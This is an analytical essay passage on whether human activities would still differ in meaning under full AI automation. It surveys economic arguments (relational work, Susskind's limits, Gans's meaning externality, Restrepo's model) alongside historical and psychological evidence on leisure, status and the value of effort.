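According to the relational view of meaning, the more closely an activity tied someone to particular other people, the more meaningful it would be in an automated world. A six-year-old in a school play wants her father in the audience, and a more attentive spectator could not take his place, whereas most patients do not mind which competent surgeon removes their tumour. On this view, an afternoon at the school play would be more meaningful than an afternoon of chess against strangers.

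This view conflicts with the equal-meaning claim in two ways. On this view, machines could not contribute everything people do, because some things, such as an apology, have to come from a particular person. Results are also not all that matters, since sitting with a dying friend is worth doing even if it changes nothing. Amodei and Lederman both fall back on something like this view when they ask what would be left.

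A traveller who reaches a hotel late at night may also want a person at the desk, but probably doesn't care which person. Economists have mostly written about people like this traveller. Their arguments may show that people would still be wanted, but not that any particular person would be.

### Paying for a human being

Alex Imas, an economist who joined Google DeepMind to study how advanced AI will change the economy, makes the best-known economic argument. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined the "relational sector" as goods and services that are valuable partly because a human was involved in providing them. People are naturally scarce, so their involvement would stay scarce when machines made other things cheap.

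Velikov's *What Will Be Scarce?*, a summary of Imas's essay of the same name, explains that spending and jobs would move to this sector not only because of Baumol's cost disease but also because people would be richer. The economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, so concerts become more expensive relative to things that factories make faster every year. Separately, higher incomes make people want more concerts. In an invented example, a household earns 100 and spends 80 on machine-made goods and 20 on things it wants from people. If its income rises to 1,000, it will not eat ten times as much, so it might spend 300 on goods and 700 on people, raising the human share of its spending from 20 to 70 per cent.

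Imas finds a precedent before industrialisation, when buyers usually knew who had made a thing and buying it was a social act. There are small signs of the same taste now. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns mentions that Starbucks is hiring more baristas and cutting back on automation because customers want people to serve them. If this taste lasted, the human baker in the previous section would have plenty of customers who liked buying from a person.

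But what people spend on something is a poor guide to how meaningful it is. If a few families owned the machines, the relational sector might consist largely of everybody else serving them. Imas's earlier research with Kristóf Madarász also suggests a less flattering reason for wanting human-made things. In Chicago Booth Review's *The Danger of Resentment and Social Exclusion* (2023), he describes "superiority seeking", the pleasure people take in having what others want and can't have. Someone might buy a potter's bowl because few people can own one, and feel no connection with the potter.

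### Susskind's three limits

The economist Daniel Susskind, who suggested that work matters largely because it fills so much of people's lives, has also asked what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He describes three limits on how far machines would replace people.

The first is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 vaccines or 10 chairs, and a carpenter can make one vaccine or one chair. The machine gives up 10 vaccines for each chair it makes, while the carpenter gives up only one. The economy gets more of both if the carpenter makes chairs, even though the machine is better at making both. Susskind's example is that Lionel Messi should leave knitting to others even if he is the world's fastest knitter.

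Susskind's second limit is that people may prefer a human to do something. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a human painted it. A dying person may want someone who feels their distress rather than just recognises it, and Susskind thinks AI has made no progress towards feeling.

The last limit is moral, because some people believe a human should decide whether a defendant goes to prison, however good a machine's verdicts are. The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that there is a kind of solidarity when one rational being judges another.

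Comparative advantage is the weakest of these under AI-driven abundance. The carpenter's chair is worth making because it frees six minutes of machine time, but that time is worth almost nothing when machines supply nearly everything at very low cost. Susskind accepts that the remaining work might not pay enough to live on. It probably wouldn't give the carpenter much sense of purpose either.

The preference for goods and services provided by people could in principle survive full automation, because machines cannot supply the human involvement that people want. It will last only if people continue to care who provides them, and psychologists have begun to test how strong the preference is. Susskind expects people to weigh it against quality. They might insist on a human doctor when the machine is slightly better but choose the machine when it is far better. They might even come to prefer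 machine-made music, in awe of a system that had absorbed more human experience than any composer.

If people want a human judge because human judges can explain their decisions, the moral limit may not last, since machines may one day explain theirs better. But if they believe a person should answer to another person, better machines make no difference. Jury service could then remain a real duty in a world of abundance, and more meaningful than counting grass, though few people would spend much of their lives on juries. Any competent juror could also take another's place. We have to look beyond paid work for activities that only one particular person can do.

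### Cowen's crowded future

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicted that people will be "drenched in meaning" for a long time, and tired out by it, because strong AI will force them to rebuild all their institutions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly every intellectual task. Cowen isn't sure people will rebuild well, and he contrasts the beautiful buildings that Buffalo, New York, put up before 1940 with the parking structures and ugly banks that came later.

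He expects the rebuilding to take much longer than the year or two that some people at Anthropic imagine, because Americans needed 40 years to make the best use of electricity. Meanwhile, he thinks there will be work collecting data for AI, taking part in experiments and helping other countries adopt AI on their own terms. Peruvians, for example, might want a human adviser to hear their concerns even if a machine could give better advice.

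Cowen does not expect mass unemployment, so most of this describes a world short of full automation. In that world, people rebuilding a hospital system are doing something useful, and the ordinary explanation of why that matters more than chess still applies. He places a life of playing the flute and petting sheep in "some very distant future", and the claim that all activities are equally meaningful begins to apply only then.

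Cowen agrees that AI will be better at logic and analytic philosophy, but thinks it will not always be better at producing meaning, because people care who made a work. He thinks it matters to readers that Hegel was a person, and to listeners that Taylor Swift sings about love as a woman who has just married. So he expects philosophers and musicians to put more of themselves into their work. He also expects charisma and meeting in person to count for more, and says he has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances since GPT-4 came out.

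Hegel's readers do seem to care who wrote the books. But Cowen also predicts fewer, more important creators, which would leave most people in the audience. A singer who divided 16 hours a day among a million admirers would have about 21 seconds a year for each, so although the admirers may love the songs, their relationship with the singer would be almost entirely one-way.

People may also not want a human even in roles where that preference seems most likely, such as the priesthood. Bostrom thought priests might keep their jobs in a shallowly redundant world, but Cowen doubts that any priest knows the Bible as well as the strongest AI models. He expects believers to take their questions to the models, leaving the clergy with less authority.

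### Life at court

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier (2026) agrees with those who predict that relationships are what will be left, writing, "I am afraid they're right." She looks for societies that already lived that way, starting with the aristocrats of eighteenth-century Europe, who were rich, did not work for pay and obtained land and offices through people they knew.

Her main example is the duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV who left famous memoirs. He had access to the best plays, music and conversation in Europe, but spent much of his life disputing which families could use a heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could keep certain hats on in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there. Catherine the Great was far more open-minded and intellectual than Saint-Simon, but her memoirs describe the same gossip and manoeuvring in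 St Petersburg.

Collier does not think the Paris salons were much better. She relies on the historian Antoine Lilti, who read what the hostesses and guests wrote and found mostly political gossip. A review of Lilti's book in Reviews in History quotes him saying that his real subject is "worldliness", and how high society kept itself distinct.

A good objection to the Versailles example is that courtiers had to scheme because the king handed out the land and the jobs. In an abundant world with a secure income for everybody, no one would need a king's favour. But that depends on who owns the machines, since a few owners could make others need their favour, as the king did.

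It is a weaker reply to Collier's other two cases. Susan Ostrander's *Women of the Upper Class* (1984) describes rich women in a Midwestern city who had never expected to take jobs. They were not especially ambitious. They entertained, steered their children towards suitable marriages and raised money for the opera and the hospitals, without caring much whether the money achieved anything. One of them admitted that "it's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying". The Italian-American families of Boston's West End, whom the sociologist Herbert Gans studied, were not rich. They had dead-end jobs they seldom thought about, and spent nearly all their free time with the same siblings, cousins and childhood friends. They too gossiped constantly, although they had no king to please.

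Collier's explanation is that people who get their dignity from belonging to a group have to defend its reputation, because whatever one member does reflects on the rest. They police each other through gossip. She grants that this is the most common way of life in history and that millions of people are happy with it. But the West Enders distrusted anyone who tried to lead, so they never organised effectively against the plan to demolish their neighbourhood, and they lost it.

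Some examples of life without a job are more attractive. In *Everyone a Darcy*, a reply to a different critic of AI, Barlow points to the hero of *Pride and Prejudice*. Mr Darcy has no profession, but he looks after an estate, acts as a magistrate and finds a wife to share this life with, and it would be odd to call any of that a hobby. Works in Progress' *Why were Victorian elites so effective?* (2026) describes a small British elite that ran the world's largest empire while drinking all night and sleeping until the afternoon. In both examples, though, other people depended on what the gentlemen did. Darcy's tenants needed a good landlord, which they wouldn't under full automation.

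If anything, Collier's cases support the claim that relationships would make some activities more meaningful than others, since her aristocrats and West Enders cared intensely about who was at dinner. But the cases also show that living by such a ranking can be stifling. It can be cruel too, because an old man whose friends have all died would come near the bottom, as he did when people were ranked by what they produced.

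### Where people would meet

The programmer Fernando Borretti's *We Won't "Just Hang Out"* (2026) doubts that there would be many relationships to rank. He thinks AI undermines three assumptions made by people who expect to spend their leisure with friends: that other people are around, that those people want their company, and that they want those people's company.

People mostly meet while doing things together for other reasons. Borretti made many of his friends by writing free software, and some by asking strangers online for help when, as a teenager, he could not install the Linux operating system. Now he would ask an AI model and never meet them. Work, universities and perhaps even cities would lose their purpose too. People who did meet would have to compete with ever better entertainment for each other's time, and many people already spend their evenings watching TikTok. Older people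 could rely on the friendships they have. But friends drift apart or die, and Borretti fears that nobody would have a way to replace them.

Borretti's first argument fits Chapman's remark that many people enjoy the company at work more than the work itself. It is less convincing as a prediction about life outside work, since children would still play with the children next door, and choirs and football teams don't depend on anybody needing a job. His point about entertainment seems stronger, because it requires only that staying at home become more tempting, even if meeting places survive. If he is right on all counts, the relational view implies that most activities would be equally meaningless, because relationships would still be what made activities meaningful but hardly anyone would have them.

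For his third point, Borretti quotes Gregory Conti, a political theorist at Princeton, who predicts that people will spend their endless leisure in "diminished, tiresome company". Conti thinks struggle makes personalities interesting, so people who had never struggled would have little to say to each other.

Conti's longer argument, in Compact's *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement*, is about vocation. He writes that a surgeon finds purpose in surgery because he believes he is healing the sick. If the surgeon operated only to feel a sense of purpose, without caring whether he helped, the feeling would not come. Conti borrows this idea from the philosopher Jon Elster, who called such states by-products because people get them only while aiming at something else. Once a machine gets the same or better results, the surgeon can no longer believe that his work matters and is left with hobbies,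 which Conti thinks are not enough for human beings.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026) replies to his Princeton colleague that machines will not use up the worthwhile things to do, because solving one problem reveals others. He also argues that cheap robots could give ordinary people the help that only aristocrats used to have, and with it more time for family, friendship, learning and art. He adds that neither leisure nor economic necessity guarantees a meaningful life.

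The first reply repeats Chace's doubt about a fully solved world and fails under full automation for the same reason. The second is compatible with full automation, but it fits oddly with Collier's essay, because she was dismayed by what aristocrats did with all that help. Klainerman can fairly say that aristocrats belonged to a closed caste defending its privileges, and that a society in which everyone had robots need not resemble one.

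Conti's remark about dull company, made elsewhere, seems exaggerated, and neither reply deals with it. People would still fall in love, lose their parents and quarrel with their brothers, which many people already talk about now. People also don't avoid young children for having no accomplishments. But Conti is probably right about some conversations. A retired nurse can tell stories about nights when it mattered what she did, and a generation without such nights wouldn't have those stories to tell.

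### Rank in a world of plenty

Saint-Simon's hats and the yachts of Bostrom's two billionaires are positional goods, as are rank, fame and a house on the best street. If everybody's income rose tenfold, every bidder for that house could offer ten times as much, so the price would rise tenfold and the same family would get it. Machines could build a perfect copy elsewhere, but the buyers want a house on that street.

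The desire for status, which Keynes thought might be insatiable, would probably survive abundance, and competition for it might intensify as people stopped having to compete for anything else. Some activities would then rank above others in prestige. Would higher prestige make them more meaningful?

Rank usually doesn't determine how meaningful an activity is. Suppose the best singer in a village choir drops to second place because a better one moves into the village. She sings exactly as well as before, with the same friends, but if rank measured meaning, her singing would now be less meaningful. She may still mind very much, and a subjectivist can say that if she cared about being the best, she has lost something that gave her life meaning. A subjectivist can also say that Saint-Simon, who cared about precedence more than almost anything, had a very meaningful life. On Wolf's view, he is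 closer to the man who loves crossword puzzles, because what gripped him had little worth.

Status can still be evidence of something better, such as skill. Singers who admire another singer have usually heard what she can do, whereas the courtiers at Versailles deferred to high birth. One way to identify positional goods is to ask whether they would be worth less if everyone had them. Owning the biggest yacht is positional in this sense, but a close friendship would be worth just as much if everyone had one. This is the best reason for distinguishing the relational view from snobbery, although some relationships are positional too, such as a friendship with a famous person that someone values mainly because others envy it.

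### When the robot is the better parent

The relational view looks strongest in families, so its hardest case is Bostrom's suggestion that parents might slightly harm their children by raising them personally. Suppose a robot never loses its temper and notices an ear infection a day sooner, and that children raised by robots grow up a little healthier, kinder and more confident. Parents who love their daughter want what is best for her, so their love seems to be a reason to let a robot raise her.

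One reply is that parents have never had to be the best available. Many children would do slightly better with another couple, but almost nobody thinks that couple should raise them. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue in *Family Values* (2014) that adults have a strong interest in raising children, which helps explain why parents only need to be good enough. This reply works if robots would be only slightly better at raising children. If children raised by robots lived twenty years longer, most parents would find it much harder to refuse to let a robot raise theirs.

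A better reply is that the comparison leaves out the good of having her own parents love the girl and spend their time on her, which a robot cannot supply however well it does everything else. For a five-year-old this seems decisive, because taking her parents away would break the most important bond she has. It is less clear for a newborn, who has no such bond yet. The bond forms largely through the feeding, washing and sitting up at night that the robot would do better. The relational view therefore gives parents a strong reason not to leave, but a weaker reason to take on the job in the first place.

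Parents might leave ear infections to a robot and keep reading the bedtime stories themselves. Rich families have long done something similar with nurses and boarding schools, and their children still knew who their parents were. But it is hard to know which chores parents can hand over, since a two-year-old may care a great deal about who puts on her shoes.

Raising a child personally might be meaningful even if it were a mistake, since meaning and moral goodness are different things. But Conti's point about by-products applies to parents as much as to surgeons. Most parents who get up at three in the morning do it for the baby, not to have a meaningful life. If they came to believe that the baby would be better off with the robot, they might find it hard to keep feeling that getting up mattered. They can honestly keep that feeling only if they are right that the child benefits from having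 them do it.

This reply also assumes that the robot does not love the child. Susskind says that today's machines feel nothing, but he allows that conscious ones would be different. If a robot could love a girl and had raised her from birth, she would want it at her school play. Relationships would still make some activities more meaningful than others, but the relationship that mattered most to her would be with a robot rather than a human.

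## Whether wealth can make up for work that no longer matters

In an abundant world, people whose work was no longer needed would be far richer than anyone doing the same job today, which would partly compensate them. Economists often ask how much money would make up for a loss. To ask this about meaning, they first have to add it to their models, most of which leave it out.

### Work as a cost

In the textbook model of labour supply, people dislike working and do it only for the wage. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, Susskind (2023) traces this idea to Adam Smith, who thought of work as "toil and trouble". In this model, full automation benefits anyone who gets a share of the output. Suppose a warehouse worker earns 100 a day and would need 60 to make up for the tedium, so the job leaves him 40 better off. If a machine takes over and he receives the 100 as a dividend, he is 100 better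 off, because he valued nothing about the job except the wage.

Susskind doubts that many economists believe real jobs are only a burden. Their formal models treat work that way, but in public they often praise it for giving people purpose. Smith offered part of a correction when he noticed that pleasant jobs can pay less than unpleasant ones. If a park ranger accepts 80 a day when a warehouse would pay 100, being outdoors must be worth at least 20 to her. Marinescu explains in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* that more advanced models include such benefits. She adds that losing a job significantly raises people's risk of dying, which would be odd if work were only a burden, although lost income may explain some of the increase.

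These models could include meaning as one more benefit, like fresh air, but Susskind quotes a 2020 review that found only two economics papers calling for this. The neglect is surprising, because the economist Robert Shiller has traced two centuries of fears about machines and found that people worried about monotony and the loss of independence as well as wages. Susskind also quotes Shiller's view that economists should care less about GDP than about "the meaning of life number".

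### A machine that nobody uses

A machine can make a worker unneeded even if nobody switches it on. In *Replaceable but Employed*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Gans (2026) models workers who, besides their pay, value producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. When a machine becomes able to do the task, the product is as useful as before but no longer depends on the worker.

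In a hypothetical example, a hospital employs a technician to read scans. She could get a job elsewhere worth 100 a day to her, so she will stay only if this one is worth at least as much. Producing useful readings is worth 10 a day to her, and knowing that patients depend on her is worth 20, so she will accept a wage of 70. A machine could read the scans equally well but would cost 75 a day to run, so the hospital has no reason to switch.

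Then the developer demonstrates the machine on television. The technician realises that her patients would be fine without her, and the 20 disappears. The hospital would now have to pay 90 to keep her, so the developer can charge a fee of almost 15 on top of the running cost and still make the sale. The technician moves to the other job and is no worse off. But the hospital now pays about 90 for readings that used to cost 70, and the developer gains only 15 of the extra 20, so everyone together is 5 a day poorer.

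In an earlier version of the paper, Gans called this a "meaning externality". An externality is an effect on other people that the person causing it does not have to take into account, such as smoke from a factory. A developer who shows that a machine can do a job makes that job less meaningful to the people who do it, and does not compensate them. In the example, the developer earns the fee because of this loss. Hospitals that never buy the machine also lose, since they have to pay their technicians 90 and get nothing extra in return. Gans distinguishes the machine's quality, which improves the readings as it rises, from its publicity, which on its own only makes human work worth less to the people doing it.

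In the model, developers also have an extra reason to automate meaningful jobs. These jobs often pay less because people will accept lower wages for them, so a machine that only had to undercut the current wage would be more profitable elsewhere. But once automation removes a job's meaning, people want more pay to do it, and the more meaningful the job was, the more expensive it becomes to hire a person instead of using the machine.

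Higher wages make up for the loss when they adjust fully, as they do if the hospital raises the technician's pay from 70 to 90 a day and keeps her. They make up for only part of it if an old contract already paid her more than she needed to stay. If she was earning 85, she could lose 15 a day before quitting, so the hospital has to add only 5 to keep her, and she bears the other 15 herself.

All of this requires an employer who still wants to employ her. Under full automation, nobody would have to offer her a raise, and the other job worth 100 would be gone too. Any compensation would have to come from a public income or part ownership of the machines.

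Gans's two sources of value also apply to the surgeon and the chess player. If workers still value producing something useful after a machine could produce it, a redundant surgeon keeps a source of value that the chess player never had, although the difference between them shrinks. But this is an assumption about what workers feel, and a defender of the equal-meaning claim could reply that producing something useful stops being a reason for pride when it would have existed anyway.

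### How much money would be enough

Suppose a person's well-being depends on consumption, c, and on how much their work matters, m, and that both are 1 today. In the first of two possible formulas, well-being is

u = 1/(0.5/c + 0.5/m).

Today this gives 1. If the person becomes a hundred times richer but their work matters only 0.4 as much, it gives about 0.80. No amount of consumption gives more than 0.80, because the shortage of m holds the total down. Economists call two goods complements when having more of one does little to replace the other, as with left and right shoes. In the second formula,

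u = (0.5√c + 0.5√m)²,

the two goods are substitutes, so plenty of one can replace the other. Well-being is again 1 today, but the richer case gives about 28. Even if the person's work did not matter at all, four times today's consumption would bring them back to 1.

The answer depends on whether wealth and mattering can substitute for each other. Even if they are complements, more wealth can make up for some loss of mattering. On the first formula, tripling consumption would make up for a fall in m to 0.6, but no amount of consumption would be enough if m fell to 0.5 or below.

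The choices people make today may not show which formula is closer to the truth. Susskind cites studies in which workers accept lower pay for a mission they believe in, so they do trade money for meaning. But under both formulas, a 1 per cent loss of mattering from today's level takes about 1 per cent more consumption to make up. The formulas differ greatly only after large losses, and few people who change jobs lose nearly all the meaning in their work.

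### A model in which automation takes the tools away

An economist applied the same idea to a whole economy in *what if people value their work mattering*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. After watching AI overtake mathematicians, the economist noticed that the usual models can easily include enjoyment of mathematics but have no standard way to include the thought that an AI has usually found the result first. The post therefore lets the marginal product of labour, the extra output from a little more work, count directly towards well-being. The algebra that follows is a reconstruction from the post's verbal description, with invented numbers.

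Each worker has k units of capital. Of these, h go into tools that people use, and the rest go into machines that need nobody. Output per worker is

y = A(k − h) + hᵃ,

where A is the productivity of the fully automated machines and a, between 0 and 1, measures how much tools contribute. The model then takes three steps:

1. The marginal product of labour is m = (1 − a)hᵃ, so work matters more when people have more tools.
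2. Investors move capital until the last unit earns the same in either use, which means that A = a·hᵃ⁻¹. When A rises, h falls, and so does m.
3. Everyone receives an equal share of the output, so consumption c equals y.

If a is one half and k is 4, automation is not worthwhile until A reaches 0.25. Above that, m = 1/(4A) and c = 4A + 1/(4A).

| Productivity of automation (A) | Consumption (c) | Mattering (m) | Well-being if complements | Well-being if substitutes |
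|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 40.03 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 10.51 |

Well-being falls at first in both columns. When automation is barely profitable, a machine produces only slightly more than the tools it replaces, so output hardly rises while workers lose some of their tools. The economist shows that this dip happens whatever the formula, as long as people value both goods. After the dip, growing wealth more than makes up for the loss if the goods are substitutes, but if they are complements, well-being falls towards zero even though everyone shares the wealth equally.

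In a middle case, the goods are complements but people care much more about consumption. If consumption gets 99 per cent of the weight in the first formula instead of half, well-being starts at about 2, peaks at about 5 when A is near 2.5, and drops below its starting point when A passes 12. The best policy in that economy would be to let AI improve only until well-being peaks.

Markets would not stop there, because investors choose between tools and machines by what each earns and ignore how much people's work matters. The loss is an externality, as in Gans's model. Gans adds that wage subsidies would not help, because they would raise pay without making work matter more.

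One commenter on the post conceded that it would be hard to justify banning AI from a single field so that people would be needed there again, but said it would be different if people's grandchildren were born wanting meaningful work into a world with no interesting problems left. Even then, the model cannot be used to judge whether a ban would be right, because it leaves out the people who would die without the drugs that a better AI would have found.

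### A measure on which everything scores zero

If A grows without limit, m falls to zero and every kind of work scores the same. This result depends on what the measure leaves out, so it doesn't prove that all activities would be equally meaningful.

Every hobby already has a marginal product of zero, yet people still rank some hobbies above others. Marginal product is also zero for a father reading his daughter a story, but high for someone who is very good at selling lottery tickets. The economist calls marginal product an imperfect proxy and accepts that people can matter outside the market.

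The model also contains only one kind of labour. A surgeon and a baker therefore matter equally in it before any automation, so it can't show automation making unequally meaningful activities equal. It shows that one source of meaning could disappear and that money might not make up for it. The conclusion that all activities would then be equally meaningful requires assuming that this was the only source, which is premise 3 of the original argument.

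### Higher wages and nobody missed

The marginal product of human work might not fall to zero. *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work if they have enough computing power. Human work would still have a price, because each hour of it would free some computing power for other uses. Average wages in the model end up higher than before. Restrepo sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

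Restrepo argues that some workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so their work in the AI economy must be worth at least as much. This assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. In the LessWrong model, by contrast, people need capital to work with, and that capital shifts to machines. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if people in the zone would need other scarce resources, though he thinks AI would also expand the supply of things like energy.

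Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. The economy cannot keep growing without more of what he calls bottleneck work, such as producing energy and advancing science, and machines would eventually do all of it, perhaps with some human help. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, such as literature, hospitality and judging court cases. Some of that work might stay entirely human, and he thinks it could go on being meaningful.

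In Restrepo's account, work such as waiting tables might stay human because so many people would be available to do it, at such low wages, that computing power would have better uses, such as defending the planet against asteroids. Imas's relational work, by contrast, survives because customers want a person. Restrepo suspects that enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch, and asks who would choose a human doctor for a sick child if a machine doctor were far better.

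Measured by marginal product, then, people in this economy would on average matter more than they do now. Restrepo concludes nearly the opposite. Today, he writes, the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but in the new one "we would not be missed". Labour's share of income would approach zero because computing power would keep growing while the population would not. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains at the top of that range would contribute about one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

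The two verdicts differ because the same output matters less to people who already have plenty. Suppose a nurse produces 100 a day when people in her country live on 100 a day, and later produces 150 a day when they live on a million. Her marginal product has risen by half, but her patients would hardly notice if she stayed at home. If mattering means that others would be worse off without her, Restrepo's remark is a better guide to her situation than her wage is.

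Wages would still differ in Restrepo's model, because a worker's wage depends on how much computing power a machine would need to replace her. A measure based on wages would therefore still rank activities, but the ranking would be strange. If folding laundry turned out to take more computing power than removing a tumour, the measure would rank a launderer's work above a surgeon's.

In a draft from July 2025, Restrepo also asked whether people would keep working once their work made no difference, or would "step aside". He cannot answer this with his model, because it takes the supply of human work as given.

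### What more income has bought

Evidence from the past might at least show whether richer people find more meaning. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, Stevenson compares income's effect on life satisfaction with its effect on meaning. In every country she studies, richer people are more satisfied with their lives, and the same percentage rise in income brings roughly the same gain at any level. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 a year adds about as much satisfaction as going from 50,000 to 100,000. She finds no income at which the gains stop.

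In a Gallup survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappeared after accounting for how religious people were. A 2024 Japanese government survey asked about *ikigai*, the everyday word for what makes life worth living. Richer people reported slightly more of it, but volunteering and taking part in community life mattered much more than money.

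So wealth probably wouldn't produce meaning by itself. These surveys offer only a weak hint that it might make up for missing meaning, since people in rich countries report less meaning yet are more satisfied overall. Most of the people surveyed also still had something useful to do, so nobody can infer from the surveys what happens when m is close to zero.

Stevenson's best historical parallel is housework. After washing machines and vacuum cleaners spread, household standards rose, and many women worked just as hard to meet them. American mothers spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965, more than mothers and fathers combined did in 2011. But the work was less necessary, and Stevenson describes a "meaning gap" among women who were constantly busy without a compelling purpose. In 1963, Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name".

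The remedy for many women was paid work. Less than a third of American women were in the labour force before the change, and about 60 per cent were by the end of the century. Full automation would remove that option. Stevenson proposes that societies give more honour to roles such as parent, neighbour, coach and volunteer, so that people's dignity no longer depends on a job. This seems sensible for parents and friends, but honouring a coach does not help much if the players would improve faster with a machine, because the respect would no longer reflect a difference the coach makes.

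In her comment on Stevenson's paper, Marinescu gives the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days* as an example of ikigai. He cleans public toilets with great care and enjoys music and trees. She argues that his specific job is unimportant and that his life is meaningful because of his attitude, which combines appreciation for everyday things with a sense of service. This comes close to the equal-meaning claim, since almost any activity would do. But his sense of service depends on people needing clean toilets. If machines cleaned them, he could still enjoy music and trees, but he would have to find another way to serve people. Marinescu also worries that nothing would push people towards their ikigai the way wages push them towards work.

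### An income or a job

Susskind distinguishes the problem of giving people an income without work from the problem of giving them meaning without it. A universal basic income, which pays everyone, and a job guarantee, which pays everyone who accepts a job from the state, solve the first problem about equally well. Their supporters disagree mostly about the second, often without saying so. Daron Acemoglu, for example, opposes relying on redistribution because he thinks people would lack a "viable social purpose" without work.

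Susskind questions the assumption that people need jobs to find meaning. Some people find meaning in their jobs, but many do not, and many find it in unpaid care, volunteering and hobbies. He concludes that work can be enough for meaning but is not necessary for it. In an abundant world, a guaranteed job would also be like digging holes, because nobody would need the results.

Susskind also sees a difficulty for liberal governments, which are supposed to stay neutral about what makes a life good. John Rawls left meaningful work off his list of the goods that a just society distributes, and Robert Nozick expected workers to accept lower wages for more meaningful jobs. Susskind points out that both assumed there would be plenty of jobs to choose from. If there aren't, a state that guarantees jobs treats work as part of a good life, while a state that only pays an income leaves people who want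 to work unable to. Neutrality is difficult here because people disagree about which activities are better. If all activities were equally meaningful, the state would have no better or worse ones to choose between.

Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, criticises both sides of this debate. Earlier economists saw work as a burden and welcomed machines that would reduce it. Others, including Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, now see work as meaningful, so they reject a basic income and want to redirect technology to keep people in good jobs. "Post-work" writers such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams still see work as something to escape. They add Marx's idea that capitalism alienates workers, and call for full automation with a basic income.

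According to Spencer, both sides misunderstand work and how far people could change it. He would use technology to shorten working hours and improve the work that remains, though he thinks radical change is unlikely. But his proposal depends on some work remaining. Under full automation, people could control how they spent their days, as he wants workers to do, but no useful jobs would be left to improve.

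Acemoglu and Johnson also appeal to studies in which people gave up considerable sums to keep working rather than live on transfers. These studies make wealth and work look like substitutes, since a larger sum might have persuaded the same people to stop working. But living on transfers is embarrassing in a society where most adults have jobs, so people may have given up part of that money to stay respectable, which they would not need to do in a world where nobody had a job.

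## Whether people value effort for its own sake

The people in Acemoglu and Johnson's studies who gave up money to keep working may have wanted to stay respectable, or they may have liked the effort itself, and we can't tell which from their choices. Psychologists can separate these motives better in a laboratory by keeping the result of a task the same and changing only how hard it was, or how hard people think it was. Full automation would do something similar, since results would no longer depend on anybody's effort. If people care about effort only because of its results, they should then value a hard pastime about as much as an easy one.

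### Hours as a sign of quality

Kruger and colleagues (2004), in *The effort heuristic*, showed people a poem and told some that it had taken the poet 4 hours and others that it had taken 18. In a second experiment, people rated two abstract paintings. Half heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People tended to give higher ratings to the work they were told had taken longer. The researchers concluded that people use effort as a rule of thumb for judging quality.

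This finding has only partly held up. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated both experiments online and got the original result for the paintings but not for the poem. A revised version of the poem experiment gave a mixed result. Participants saw two paintings but only one poem, so perhaps the number of hours means little to people without a comparison.

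Even the painting result doesn't show that people value effort for its own sake. They may treat effort as a sign of quality, as someone does who picks the restaurant with the longest queue because they think the food must be good. If machines made excellent paintings in seconds, hours of work would be poor evidence of quality, and people might stop caring how long a painting took.

Experiments on moral judgment come closer, because they involve effort that achieves nothing extra. *Is it Worth the Hustle?* found that people in Germany and Mexico gave moral credit for such effort, though the strength of the effect varied. It predicted that older people would do this more than younger people, but found no such pattern. However, participants were judging a worker's character, and they could admire the worker's endurance without thinking the time was well spent, as with Bradford's novelist who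 writes in agony.

### The IKEA effect

People also put a higher price on things they have made themselves. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) gave 52 people an IKEA storage box, which some had to assemble and others received ready-made. The builders bid 63 per cent more for it, about 78 cents against 48. The box holds the same amount whoever assembles it, so the difference can't easily reflect its usefulness. In another experiment, people who folded clumsy origami valued it about as much as an expert's, and expected others to agree.

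Norton and colleagues report that effort did not add value when people failed to finish what they were building, or when they built something and then took it apart. Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec had found a similar effect in 2008, when they paid people to build small Lego robots for a fee that fell with each one. The experimenter left some participants' finished robots on the desk, but took other participants' robots apart while they built the next, which the researchers called the Sisyphus condition. The first group built about 11 robots on average before stopping and the second about 7, although the robots were equally useless.

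*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) confirmed that people pay more for products they assemble, and attributed this to a feeling of ownership. Labour would then matter because it makes the box feel like one's own. Marsh and colleagues reported in 2018 that children's valuation of things they had made did not depend on how much effort they had put in, which supports this explanation. If it is right, the effect should survive abundance, since a machine can make a better box but can't make one that I built. (Almost anything a person makes can feel like their own, though, so the effect doesn't by itself favour a cello over a matchstick cathedral.)

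### The effort paradox

Economists and psychologists have usually treated effort as a cost, but *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that people also value it. People and other animals usually take the easier of two routes to the same reward. But they can value a reward more when they have worked for it, and people sometimes climb mountains or run ultramarathons because it is hard.

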